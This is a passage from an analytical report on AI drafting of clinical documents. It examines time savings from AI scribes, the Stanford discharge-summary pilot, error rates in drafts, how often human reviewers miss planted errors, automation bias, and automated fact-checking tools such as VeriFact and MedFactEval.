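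Measured gains in output, as distinct from time saved, have so far been small. The extra half-visit per week in the JAMA study brought in about $167 a month in estimated revenue per adopter, before the cost of the scribe. UCSF reports a larger effect among its own physicians, a 5.8% rise in relative value units, which US insurers use to measure and pay for physicians' work, with no increase in denied claims. Those units can rise because a doctor sees more patients or because a fuller note justifies a higher billing level for the same visit. A hospital might value either, but a higher bill for the same visit doesn't mean that anyone worked faster. Rotenstein and colleagues say that higher billing levels could also explain their own revenue figure.

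### The Stanford pilot of MedAgentBrief

A discharge summary is a harder test than a visit note because the doctor may have met the patient only recently. Stanford tried MedAgentBrief on a 24-bed unit from August 1 to October 11, 2025. Each night, the system drafted hospital course summaries from the notes. The unit's 11 hospitalists, doctors who specialize in hospital care, received the drafts by secure email each morning and could use, edit or ignore them.

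The system wrote a new draft for each patient every day, producing 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. Physicians used AI text in 219 final summaries (57%), a high rate given that the drafts arrived by email and physicians didn't have to open them.

They gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the omissions were mostly plans for stable chronic conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that the draft mentioned but didn't stress enough. Physicians judged that 88 of the drafts could have gone out unedited with no potential for harm. They rated 11 for possible mild harm, 9 of them as unlikely to cause it, and one, the antibiotic case, as likely to cause moderate harm. (Stanford's news article gives 21 ratings of mild harm, but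 that would make 110 ratings for 100 drafts.)

Only seven of the physicians had enough earlier data to compare times. Their median time per discharge summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, but the change was not significant (p = 0.13). Five of the seven got faster and two got slower, by up to 1.5 minutes. TechTarget calls the 2.9-minute difference the average saving, while Stanford describes the savings as three minutes at best. If Stanford is right, the typical saving was smaller.

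It is also doubtful that the log captured all the checking. A doctor who read the draft in her email was outside the record, and one who opened a progress note to verify a claim may have been outside the part of the record that counts as the discharge summary. Discarded drafts have a cost too. With the invented numbers from earlier and 3 minutes of verification, each draft that a doctor uses saves 4 minutes, but each one she reads and rejects loses 2. At the pilot's rate of use, the average gain per discharge would be:

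0.57 × 4 − 0.43 × 2 ≈ 1.4 minutes

The physicians thought they were saving far more time. Stanford puts their estimate at over 10 minutes per summary, and TechTarget reports that nearly a third estimated more than 15, which is impossible if the whole task took 10.7 minutes beforehand. People probably misjudge time when work feels easier, which is also the researchers' explanation. In the UCSF study that Becker's describes, 86.5% of physicians felt that their scribe had cut their documentation time, but that feeling did not correlate strongly with the measured change.

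But the log may also have missed some of the time saved. April Liang estimates 15 to 30 minutes for a summary, well above the logged median, perhaps because she includes time spent reading the chart before writing. If the draft shortened that reading, the log would not have recorded the time saved as part of the summary. To settle which explanation is right, a study would have to time the whole discharge, from opening the chart to signing.

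The Stanford pilot had no control group, so note time in late summer was compared with note time in the months before. In UCLA's trial, note time fell by about 7% even in the control group, which had no new software. Stanford's drop was larger, at about 27%, but seven physicians are too few for much confidence.

The safety figures are also limited because feedback covers 88 of the 219 drafts that physicians used but only 12 of the 165 that they didn't, and physicians presumably rejected the worst drafts more often. Busy physicians could also report only the errors they noticed, and the next section considers whether readers notice such errors. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of how often the drafts were wrong, though they are reasonable evidence that the drafts were seldom dangerous to patients on this unit, who were less severely ill than patients in many hospitals.

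Stanford kept the tool in routine use for another six months, then turned it off in April 2026 to switch to a similar one from its record supplier.

### Systematic reviews and clinical study reports

Researchers have claimed far larger time savings for systematic reviews. Otto-SR, a workflow of language models, screens articles, extracts their data and judges each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its methods distorted the result. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao states that Otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an international organization known for rigorous reviews, in two days. Cao estimates that the same work would take people about 12 work-years.

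This claim comes from the tool's own developers, and it is unclear from the abstract whether the two days include any human checking. A version of the same team's preprint, also titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, omits both the two days and the 12 work-years. It adds that two people reviewed every discrepancy and verified the outputs behind the new meta-analyses (calculations that combine results from several studies), but doesn't report how long this took. The two days are impressive as evidence of drafting time, but a net saving can't be calculated without the time spent checking.

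The estimate of 12 work-years is also questionable. It seems to come from counting each review as a year's work, but a review that takes a year doesn't occupy a person full-time, because teams spend some of that time waiting for co-authors, library articles and journals. An update should also take less work than a new review, since the original authors have already worked out the question, search strategy and inclusion rules.

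Otto-SR's accuracy results are stronger. In a test on 32,357 citations, it found 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level human researchers, and correctly excluded about the same share of irrelevant ones (97.9% against 98.1%). It extracted data correctly for 93.1% of 4,495 items, compared with 79.7% for the humans. Across the 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Adding the extra studies made the results of two reviews statistically significant and removed the significance of a third.

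These results support a serious argument for spending less time on checking. If humans make three times as many extraction errors as otto-SR, a team that repeats all of its work by hand may introduce more mistakes than it removes. But a 6.9% error rate across 4,495 items still means about 310 wrong values, and the rate doesn't identify them. Checking every item at one minute each would take about 75 hours. Checking only the values that the main result depends on would take much less time but leave errors in the rest of the data.

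Outsiders have had little opportunity to test any of this. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page by a university librarian, says the tool had not been publicly released as of 2026 and that the librarian couldn't assess it without access. Studies of other systems are less favorable. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports 57.5% or 70% agreement with Cochrane's overall judgments, depending on which version of the question the models answered. Otto-SR scored 0.98 using the same assessment tool, but the numbers aren't directly comparable. Its score is a coefficient that gives partial credit for near misses, and it was measured against a reference that the Otto-SR team had corrected.

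*Human researchers are superior to large language models* concludes that models are markedly inferior to human experts at producing systematic reviews. That conclusion applies to models without carefully designed prompts, while otto-SR is a purpose-built workflow, so the two findings can both be true. Research teams should expect to make quite different amounts of correction depending on whether they buy a tested workflow or paste articles into a chatbot.

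The same formula applies to clinical study reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a medical writer needs 100 hours for a first draft and a company advertises software that produces one in ten minutes. If she then spends 10 hours reading the draft, 50 checking its numbers against the statistical tables and 25 rewriting, she saves 15 hours. The ten minutes may be accurate, but it covers only drafting, and a claim about speed also has to include the reading, checking and rewriting. Claims measured in weeks need even more care, because a report can wait weeks for comments from statisticians and physicians, and faster drafting doesn't shorten that wait. The total should also include the hours those colleagues spend checking.

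### Whether lower effort is a benefit in itself

Faster drafts mean faster work only when writing the draft was the slow part and checking it is quick. That can be true of a routine visit note, when the doctor remembers the conversation. It is much less likely for a discharge summary or a trial report, where much of the work is finding out what is true.

Someone could still want an AI scribe that saves little time, because writing is tiring and doctors are exhausted. The evidence that scribes ease this burden is better than the evidence that they save time. In the UCLA trial, DAX users saved no significant time, but their task load fell by 39.9 points on a 400-point scale compared with the control group, and their work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Nabla did save time, but its reductions in task load and exhaustion were slightly smaller and narrowly missed significance.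 This suggests a scribe can make work feel lighter without saving time. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, the JAMA study's senior author, similarly considers the time savings too modest to fully account for the drop in burnout that earlier studies had found.

The physicians in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, and people who are pleased with a new tool may report less exhaustion for that reason alone. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* describes a crossover trial that randomized 160 clinicians between two scribes. Burnout fell from baseline with both, but every clinician got a scribe, so there was no comparison group without one. The Stanford pilot also lacked such a group. Exhaustion there fell significantly, from 1.75 to 1.20 on the same 0-to-4 scale, but rose for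 two of the ten physicians who answered.

Stanford's researchers attribute the drop in exhaustion to "cognitive offloading", the idea that revising a draft tires a doctor less than writing one. This is plausible, and it would explain why the physicians overestimated their savings. But their mental workload scores fell only from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, which was not significant, and three of the ten physicians reported a higher load than before. With ten people, the pilot can't show whether offloading caused the drop in exhaustion.

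It also matters which work the tool removes. Sparing a doctor the typing makes her less tired at no loss to the patient, but sparing her from reading the chart may remove the step at which she would have noticed that a patient's blood thinner had changed. A survey about exhaustion would show an improvement in both cases. Sometimes a draft also brings up something the doctor would have missed. Liang describes one that drew attention to a patient's anemia, which wasn't the reason for the hospital stay but was important for the family doctor to know about. She said she didn't save much time on such cases but found the drafts very helpful.

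Lower effort is a benefit and is reasonable to pay for, as long as the hospital doesn't also treat it as spare capacity. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the Stanford researchers warn that the benefit could disappear if hospitals then expect doctors to see more patients. None of the five health systems in the JAMA study required scribe users to book extra visits. A hospital that did so because its time logs showed savings might be filling time its doctors need for checking.

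## Review: whether people who read a draft find its errors

Most hospitals that use AI drafts rely on review to make them safe. A reviewer can compare the text with her memory of the patient and her medical knowledge, and check whether it contradicts itself. Mrs. Dunn's summary passed all three checks when Dr. Marsh read it, although it listed the wrong blood thinner. Several studies of review also let people consult the record, so they partly measured verification.

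The argument for relying on review runs as follows:

1. AI drafts contain errors.
2. A qualified person reads every draft before signing it.
3. A qualified person who reads a draft notices its errors and corrects them.
4. So the signed documents are safe.

In *From authoring to editing*, an article on medical training, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out that reviewers must be competent and must actually do the review, and write that the published evidence "speaks to neither". That is fair for most studies of ambient scribes, which measured time and workload, but experiments with planted errors and a few studies of hospital summaries do provide some evidence.

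### Errors in drafts, by kind

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at UC Davis in 2024. Physicians rated 356 drafts of their own visit notes, recording each kind of error and how much harm it could do if left uncorrected.

| Kind of error | Share of drafts | Share of drafts where the error was serious |
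|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias against a group of patients | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no reported problem, and 5.3% had at least one serious error. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, though the doctor had not proposed it. Omissions were the most common error, as in the Stanford pilot, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious.

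These rates are probably too low. The physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, and any error they overlooked is missing from the table.

Comparing notes with transcripts avoids this problem. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The full count, *One note in three* (2026), found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the UC Davis figure, although the two teams defined an omission differently.

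Error rates also depend on the document. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes Y-KNOT, which drafts two kinds of document at Severance Hospital in Seoul. Before the hospital introduced it, two physicians rated 100 drafts of each kind. For safety, emergency discharge summaries averaged 4.73 out of 5, while preanesthetic assessments, which summarize a patient's background before surgery, averaged 3.88. The physicians also rated how each preanesthetic draft would affect medical decisions. Of these 200 ratings, 34.5% were positive, 49% were neutral and 16.5% were negative.

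Those are two people's predictions about a small model, and nobody observed an actual decision. But although the developers had deliberately kept medical judgments, such as the anesthesiologist's opinion, out of the drafts, the raters thought that a plain summary of a patient's history would sometimes make a decision worse.

### Whether anyone reads the draft

Most of the evidence on how people read drafts comes from asking clinicians. In the survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, users of generative AI said they verified 70% of its output on average. They checked less if they trusted the tools more, and more if they had already encountered errors. Leaving the other 30% unchecked isn't necessarily negligent, since experienced users may concentrate on the passages where they expect mistakes.

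In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 British general practitioners who used an AI scribe found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. When asked how much of it they corrected, 41% said nearly all and 16% said a tenth or less. Those who corrected a tenth or less may have had good drafts, or may have read them quickly.

Researchers can count edits from software logs instead of relying on self-report. At UC Davis, the scribe's vendor supplied these counts for 960 notes. Physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of notes unedited. They may have left a note unedited because the draft was good or because they didn't read it. About two-thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem, so physicians could have left many more notes unedited without leaving in any error they knew of.

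Clinicians' edits to a draft might not show that they read it carefully, because many edits have nothing to do with errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected doses and names, but also turned paragraphs into lists, moved a patient's surgical history to its proper heading and deleted repetition.

The average share of words that individual physicians at UC Davis changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty probably explains some of the range, since the median was 34.4% in otolaryngology and 8.3% in family practice. A physician who changes few words may speak in a way that suits the software, or may sign without reading. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring how editing changes over time, which seems more useful than setting a minimum amount of editing. For example, a drop from 20% to 2% in one physician's edits should be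 investigated if the software and the clinic have stayed the same.

A study at NYU Langone Health gives a better reason not to treat light editing as a sign of accuracy. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' hospital course summaries with AI versions for 100 admissions from December 2023. Residents had ten minutes to read a patient's record and then three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing whether a physician or the AI had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physician text.

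Senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin. They found fewer confabulations (erroneous or invented statements) in the physician's version in 52 of 200 comparisons, fewer in the AI's in 19, and no difference in 129. The residents had therefore edited the AI text less and left more false material in it.

Most of the differences were slight, and the senior physicians attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward language or events in the wrong order. The system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had to work from summaries of summaries, which newer models no longer need. The edited AI versions were also more complete, and overall quality was about equal. The residents likely left errors in because three minutes was too short or because the AI's mistakes were harder to spot in tidy prose. They can't have been deferring to the AI, because they didn't know which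 drafts it had written.

### Experiments with planted errors

Experimenters can count the errors reviewers miss only if they know where the errors are. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the dismissal of a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it.

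In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

The experiment also supports the doubts about editing rates as a measure of review. Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent each faulty reply without any edits, while at least 65% left the error in. At least a fifth of the physicians therefore edited each reply but missed its error, and a log of edits would have shown them as active reviewers.

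The study included only 20 physicians and four errors, so the exact rate is uncertain. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians had no memory of them and knew that a missed error would harm no one. A doctor reading a note of her own visit should do better. But a hospital doctor who takes over a patient's care on the day of discharge may depend on the text nearly as much as the physicians in Biro's study did.

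*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested Y-KNOT's emergency summaries with reviewers who already knew the cases. Six physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand and, after an hour's break, edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the claim, and the least experienced one left it in.

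That is a much better result than Biro's, but it concerns a single error, and the physicians had just written up the case themselves. Their edits also didn't clearly make the notes more accurate. Independent physicians scored the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited ones for correctness (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5) and completeness. These differences were no longer significant when the analysis included only the first 50 cases each rater scored.

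The best result for human review comes from older speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed the notes. Speech-recognition errors often look odd. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe a newer scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care, which hardly anyone would sign by accident. The same scribe once added advice to continue chemotherapy to a cardiology note after the patient mentioned having had cancer. A tired reader could easily accept that error because it fits the patient's history. If newer software removes the nonsensical errors first, the remaining ones will be harder to find.

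### Automation bias

Researchers often attribute missed errors to automation bias, the tendency to scrutinize a machine's output too little. Most experiments on it concern diagnoses rather than documents. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

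Other kinds of advice have similar effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved without help. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that a randomized study of physicians using a language model also found significant automation bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI recommendations in a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues.

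Complacency and bias are usually explained in terms of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced both to how people divide limited attention among tasks. People are especially likely to skip an independent check when they are under heavy mental load. They also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Both are problems for discharge summaries, which busy doctors sign and which can take a long search through the record to confirm.

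However, people don't always defer to a draft. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's report on the patient before the appointment. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of specialists who had no report, which is evidence against wholesale copying. The comparison doesn't test whether any specialist adopted a particular mistake.

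Reviewers can also reject correct text. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 15 surgeons rated ten AI summaries, each shown beside the physician's own note. Of the 35 lowest ratings for correctness, 26 were for supposed errors in the number of days since the operation. When the researchers checked the dates against the records, all ten AI summaries were right and four of the ten physician notes were wrong. The surgeons had probably trusted the physician's note when the two disagreed. If they had been editing the drafts, they might have replaced a correct date with a wrong one.

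*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) likewise found that physicians both trusted wrong outputs and distrusted correct ones. Both problems were less severe with a system that used tools and let physicians see its reasoning. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious of everything might therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones.

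### Why omissions are hard to see

A false statement gives the reader something to react to. A doctor who knows the drug may pause at a wrong dose. To notice an omission, she has to think of what should be in the note and then find that it isn't there. Everything about apixaban in Mrs. Dunn's final summary was correct, so a reader had to wonder about Mrs. Dunn's previous drug to see the problem.

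The explanation is convincing, but there is less evidence for it in people than one might expect. Fox and colleagues found that language models checking notes were far worse at detecting omissions than false statements. They also note that Biro's physicians caught both kinds of error at roughly the same rate. Biro's four errors are too few to settle the matter, and a missed emergency in a child may be easier to notice than a missing line about an old prescription.

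People also disagree about what counts as an omission. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently judged lists of possible omissions from 25 AI-written hospital course summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary from the better list, but both confirmed only 2.84. Still, they agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. Clinicians can often recognize a missing fact when shown it, which is much easier than finding it unprompted.

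Some omissions may not matter. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 emergency drafts. When the six physicians wrote up the same cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the item that was missing from the draft. The researchers infer that the items were unimportant. The result could also mean that physicians and software overlook the same things, in which case a physician is a poor check on the software.

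### Better drafts, the same number of faulty notes

If reviewers miss some errors, the number of faulty notes that a hospital signs depends on the drafts and the reviewers together:

Faulty notes signed = drafts × share with an error × share of those that reviewers miss

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of them. They correct 120 and sign 80. A new version of the software then halves the errors, but the reviewers relax and catch only 20%:

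- Old version: 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 80
- New version: 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 80

The hospital still signs as many faulty notes as it did before it bought better software. But its reviewers now find an error in one draft in fifty, down from about one in eight. After a few weeks of finding so few errors, it would be natural for them to read faster.

Biro and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in their experiment, because most of the drafts were fine, and reliable automation makes people less vigilant. But their experiment and that of Dratsch and colleagues each used only one error rate, so neither can show how far detection falls as drafts improve, and the drop from 60% to 20% is an assumption.

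A pathology trial gives some reason to doubt such a steep fall. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), which gave pathologists good reason to check its work less closely. Yet they lost a correct diagnosis by adopting an AI error in only 12 observations. However, they were already examining the tissue image, whereas a doctor reading a discharge summary has to look up the evidence.

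A large enough improvement in the drafts would also outweigh poor review. If errors in the drafts fell by 90%, only 20 of the 1,000 would be faulty, and the hospital would sign fewer faulty notes than before even if nobody read them. Declining vigilance matters most when drafts are good enough for reviewers to trust but still contain a fair number of errors. About a third of the UC Davis drafts contained a reported problem and 5.3% a serious one, which seems to put them in that range.

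### Errors in notes written without AI

Supporters of AI drafting reply that AI drafts should be compared with the notes doctors write unaided, which also contain errors. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their standard is strict, since a sensible doctor leaves out much of what a patient mentions. But the wrong dates that Gao and colleagues reported are plain errors, and an automated screen flagged possible date errors in another 6.35% of 4,538 physician summaries.

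Unreviewed AI drafts may be better on average than reports written by physicians. In Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026), *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, primary care physicians rated unreviewed AI reports and physician-written reports for the same 120 patients at a Spanish hospital. The AI reports averaged 8.14 out of 10 and the physician-written reports 7.30. The size of the difference is uncertain because the raters knew which reports were AI-generated and only one person rated each case.

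This is a strong argument for using the drafts, but it doesn't support the argument from review. If a hospital's notes improve because the software writes well, the hospital can't credit the people who read the drafts. The average note can also improve while the errors become more dangerous. A better family history doesn't make up for a missed penicillin allergy, and the Spanish AI reports were worse on allergies. They tended to use stock phrases that left it unclear whether anyone had confirmed that the patient had none.

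### Training, shorter drafts and protected time

Training is the most popular proposal for improving review. Raka and colleagues want medical students and residents to practice on notes with planted omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations, and to compare how many errors they think they caught with how many they actually caught. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the program yet. Clinicians who had come across errors reported checking more, which indirectly supports the proposal, but this may be because careful people notice more errors.

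Residents would be a sensible group to start with, because they have the most to gain from the software and because inexperienced readers were the most likely to accept a mistake in the experiments by Dratsch and by Song. Raka and colleagues note that in the JAMA study of five health systems, residents with a scribe spent 94 fewer minutes in the record per eight scheduled hours, about seven times the average saving.

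Shorter drafts would leave reviewers with fewer claims to read. AI drafts tend to be long. At NYU they averaged 282 words, against 226 for the physicians' summaries, and residents cut them to 237. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages also found that AI replies often ran too long and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. But neither study tested whether shortening drafts helped readers find more errors. Cutting a draft can also introduce omissions, so a shorter text could contain fewer false statements and still be less safe.

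The case for protected time rests on the research into attention and on the NYU residents' three-minute limit. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. The residents would probably have removed more confabulations with more time, but the NYU study had no group with a longer limit. A hospital could test this fairly cheaply by planting errors in practice drafts and giving half of its reviewers twice as long. Rereading a draft can't reveal an error like the one in Mrs. Dunn's summary, so the test should also track how often reviewers use the extra time to open the patient's record.

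## Verification of clinical text against the record

Dr. Okoro found the wrong blood thinner in Mrs. Dunn's summary by comparing one claim with the patient's record. Verification needs a claim, a source and a procedure for comparing them. If a hospital tells its doctors to "verify" AI drafts without naming a source or a procedure, they will mostly review the drafts instead of verifying them.

### One claim at a time

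A full check of a summary has four steps:

1. Split the text into single claims. "She goes home on warfarin, with a clotting test in a week" contains two, and one could be right while the other is wrong.
2. Find the passages in the record that bear on each claim.
3. Judge whether the record supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
4. Go through the record for facts that the summary should have included but didn't.

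For Mrs. Dunn's draft, the first three steps might produce this:

| Claim in the draft | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She came in with pneumonia | The same diagnosis in the admission note | Supported |
| She goes home on warfarin | A switch to apixaban on day four | Contradicted |
| She needs a clotting test in a week | Nothing about a test after discharge | Absent |

Dr. Okoro checked only the second row. If she had also checked the third, she would probably have removed the request for a clotting test, which later misled the family doctor. But checking every row would not have shown her that the draft should also say the hospital had stopped warfarin. The draft made no claim about it, so she would have had to start from the record and look for what was missing.

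Doing these checks by hand is slow. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians judged 13,290 statements from hospital course summaries against the patients' notes, with three clinicians judging each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment. The AI-written summaries typically contained 28 single claims, so at that rate one person would need more than an hour to check a summary, before looking for omissions. Single claims may be quicker to judge than the whole sentences that made up some of the statements, and a doctor who knows the patient should also be quicker. But she would have to work about six times as fast to check a summary in the 10.7 minutes that Stanford's physicians needed to write one unaided.

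### Checking every claim with software

*Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a model that rated summaries of patient records on nine qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for physicians, and its scores agreed closely with theirs. But the scores apply to whole summaries, so a doctor can't tell from them which claim to correct.

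VeriFact, from Stanford, automates the first three steps. A language model splits the summary into claims and the patient's notes into short statements of fact. For each claim, a search tool retrieves up to 50 facts. The model then labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason. The "not supported" label includes partly supported claims and contradictions. In one example, a summary stated that a man needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact marked the claim as not supported because the nursing notes showed that he had the tube for a procedure.

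Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from a public database of intensive care records. On AI-written summaries, its labels matched the clinicians' majority label for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of individual claims. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the version of the study later published in NEJM AI, and reports the researchers' conclusion that automated checking can be more consistent than manual review.

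This comparison favors VeriFact because the team compared it with a majority vote, which cancels out many individual errors, but compared each clinician with another fallible clinician. If two equally accurate people make independent mistakes and agree 88.5% of the time, each is right about 94% of the time (0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89). The same calculation gives about 92% for sentences. On this rough estimate, VeriFact is about as good as one clinician at judging sentences and somewhat worse at judging single claims.

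Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many false claims the software catches, because most claims are true. In the paper's worked example, 27 of 30 claims were supported, so a program that approved everything would have scored 90%. Clinicians also found the false claims hard to judge. When at least one of the three thought the record didn't support a claim in an AI summary, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. That is about the rate expected if one of the three always dissented, so the "correct" answer was often decided by a two-to-one vote.

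The amount of material the software retrieved mattered most. With otherwise identical settings, agreement on single claims rose from 70.9% with 5 facts to 88.8% with 50. Restricting the search to the current hospital stay lowered agreement to 83.6%. Putting the facts in date order made little difference to the best versions, and Chung and colleagues suggest that the model made little use of timing. That would be a serious weakness in Mrs. Dunn's case, where an early note supports the warfarin and a later one contradicts it.

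### Checking a few chosen facts

VeriFact can't detect omissions, which were the most common error in both the Stanford pilot and the UC Davis study. MedFactEval, which Grolleau and colleagues used to compare MedAgentBrief with a single prompt, can detect some of them because it starts from facts that a summary ought to contain. The senior physicians took three key facts per patient from the doctor's original discharge summary, and could use suggestions from a language model. A jury of ten models then decided by majority vote whether the AI summary included each fact, and voted separately on whether the summary contradicted it.

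The researchers tested whether this jury could stand in for a physician, using 60 summaries, two for each of 30 patients. MedAgentBrief had produced half with GPT-4o and half with DeepSeek-R1. Seven physicians judged whether each key fact was present, and their majority judgment was the standard. For comparison, the researchers measured how well each physician agreed with the majority of the other six.

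They reported agreement as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1, or 100%, means they always agree. On the GPT-4o summaries, the jury's kappa was 81% and the average physician's was 67%.

The jury found 65% of the key facts in these summaries. If the physicians' majority found the same share, chance agreement would be 0.65² + 0.35² ≈ 0.545. A kappa of 81% would then mean agreement on about 91% of the facts, and a kappa of 67% would mean agreement on about 85%. There were only 90 facts, so the jury's lead is about six facts.

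That is why the confidence intervals are so wide, running from 66% to 92% for the jury and from 49% to 83% for a single physician. The difference between the two could range from 1 point in the physician's favor to 29 points in the jury's. Grolleau and colleagues claim only that the jury is no more than 10 points worse than a physician, and the data for the GPT-4o summaries support this well.

The result for the DeepSeek-R1 summaries is less convincing. The jury's kappa was 75%, 2 points above a single physician's, and the interval for the difference runs from −11 to 15. The lower end is just beyond the 10-point margin, which is hard to reconcile with the reported P value of less than 0.001.

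Checking only three facts per patient also leaves most of each summary untested. According to Grolleau and colleagues, 46 of the 90 facts concerned diagnoses and 36 concerned changes in treatment, but only 5 were follow-up actions. The test could therefore show very little about whether the summaries recorded follow-up correctly.

The jury's verdict depends on which facts the clinician lists. If Dr. Weiss had listed "switched from warfarin to apixaban", the jury should have flagged both the original draft and the final version Mrs. Dunn's family doctor received. If she had listed only "goes home on apixaban", the final version would have passed. Grolleau and colleagues want clinicians to list key facts for their own patients so that the jury can check each draft as it arrives. This would work only for facts the clinician already knows, and a doctor who takes over on the day of discharge may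 not know about a switch on day four.

### Repairing the draft before a clinician sees it

VeriFact and MedFactEval report problems for someone to fix, whereas *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) presents a system that tries to fix them itself. The system first shortens the source by keeping the sentences that a language model's internal signals mark as important, and drafts a summary from them. It then looks for weakly supported sentences in the summary by measuring how much the model drew on the source while generating each one, and by having a model judge whether the source supports it. The system rewrites the sentences that fail either test and checks again.

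A software component called the Clinical Supervisor decides when to stop, without a clinician's involvement. It ends the process when the average support score stops changing, when a round finds no new problem sentences, or after a maximum number of rounds. A sentence the system has flagged twice and failed to fix can therefore remain in the finished summary. The rewriting step also works from the shortened source. If the shortening had dropped the note about Mrs. Dunn's switch, the system might have flagged the warfarin but would have had nothing to replace it with.

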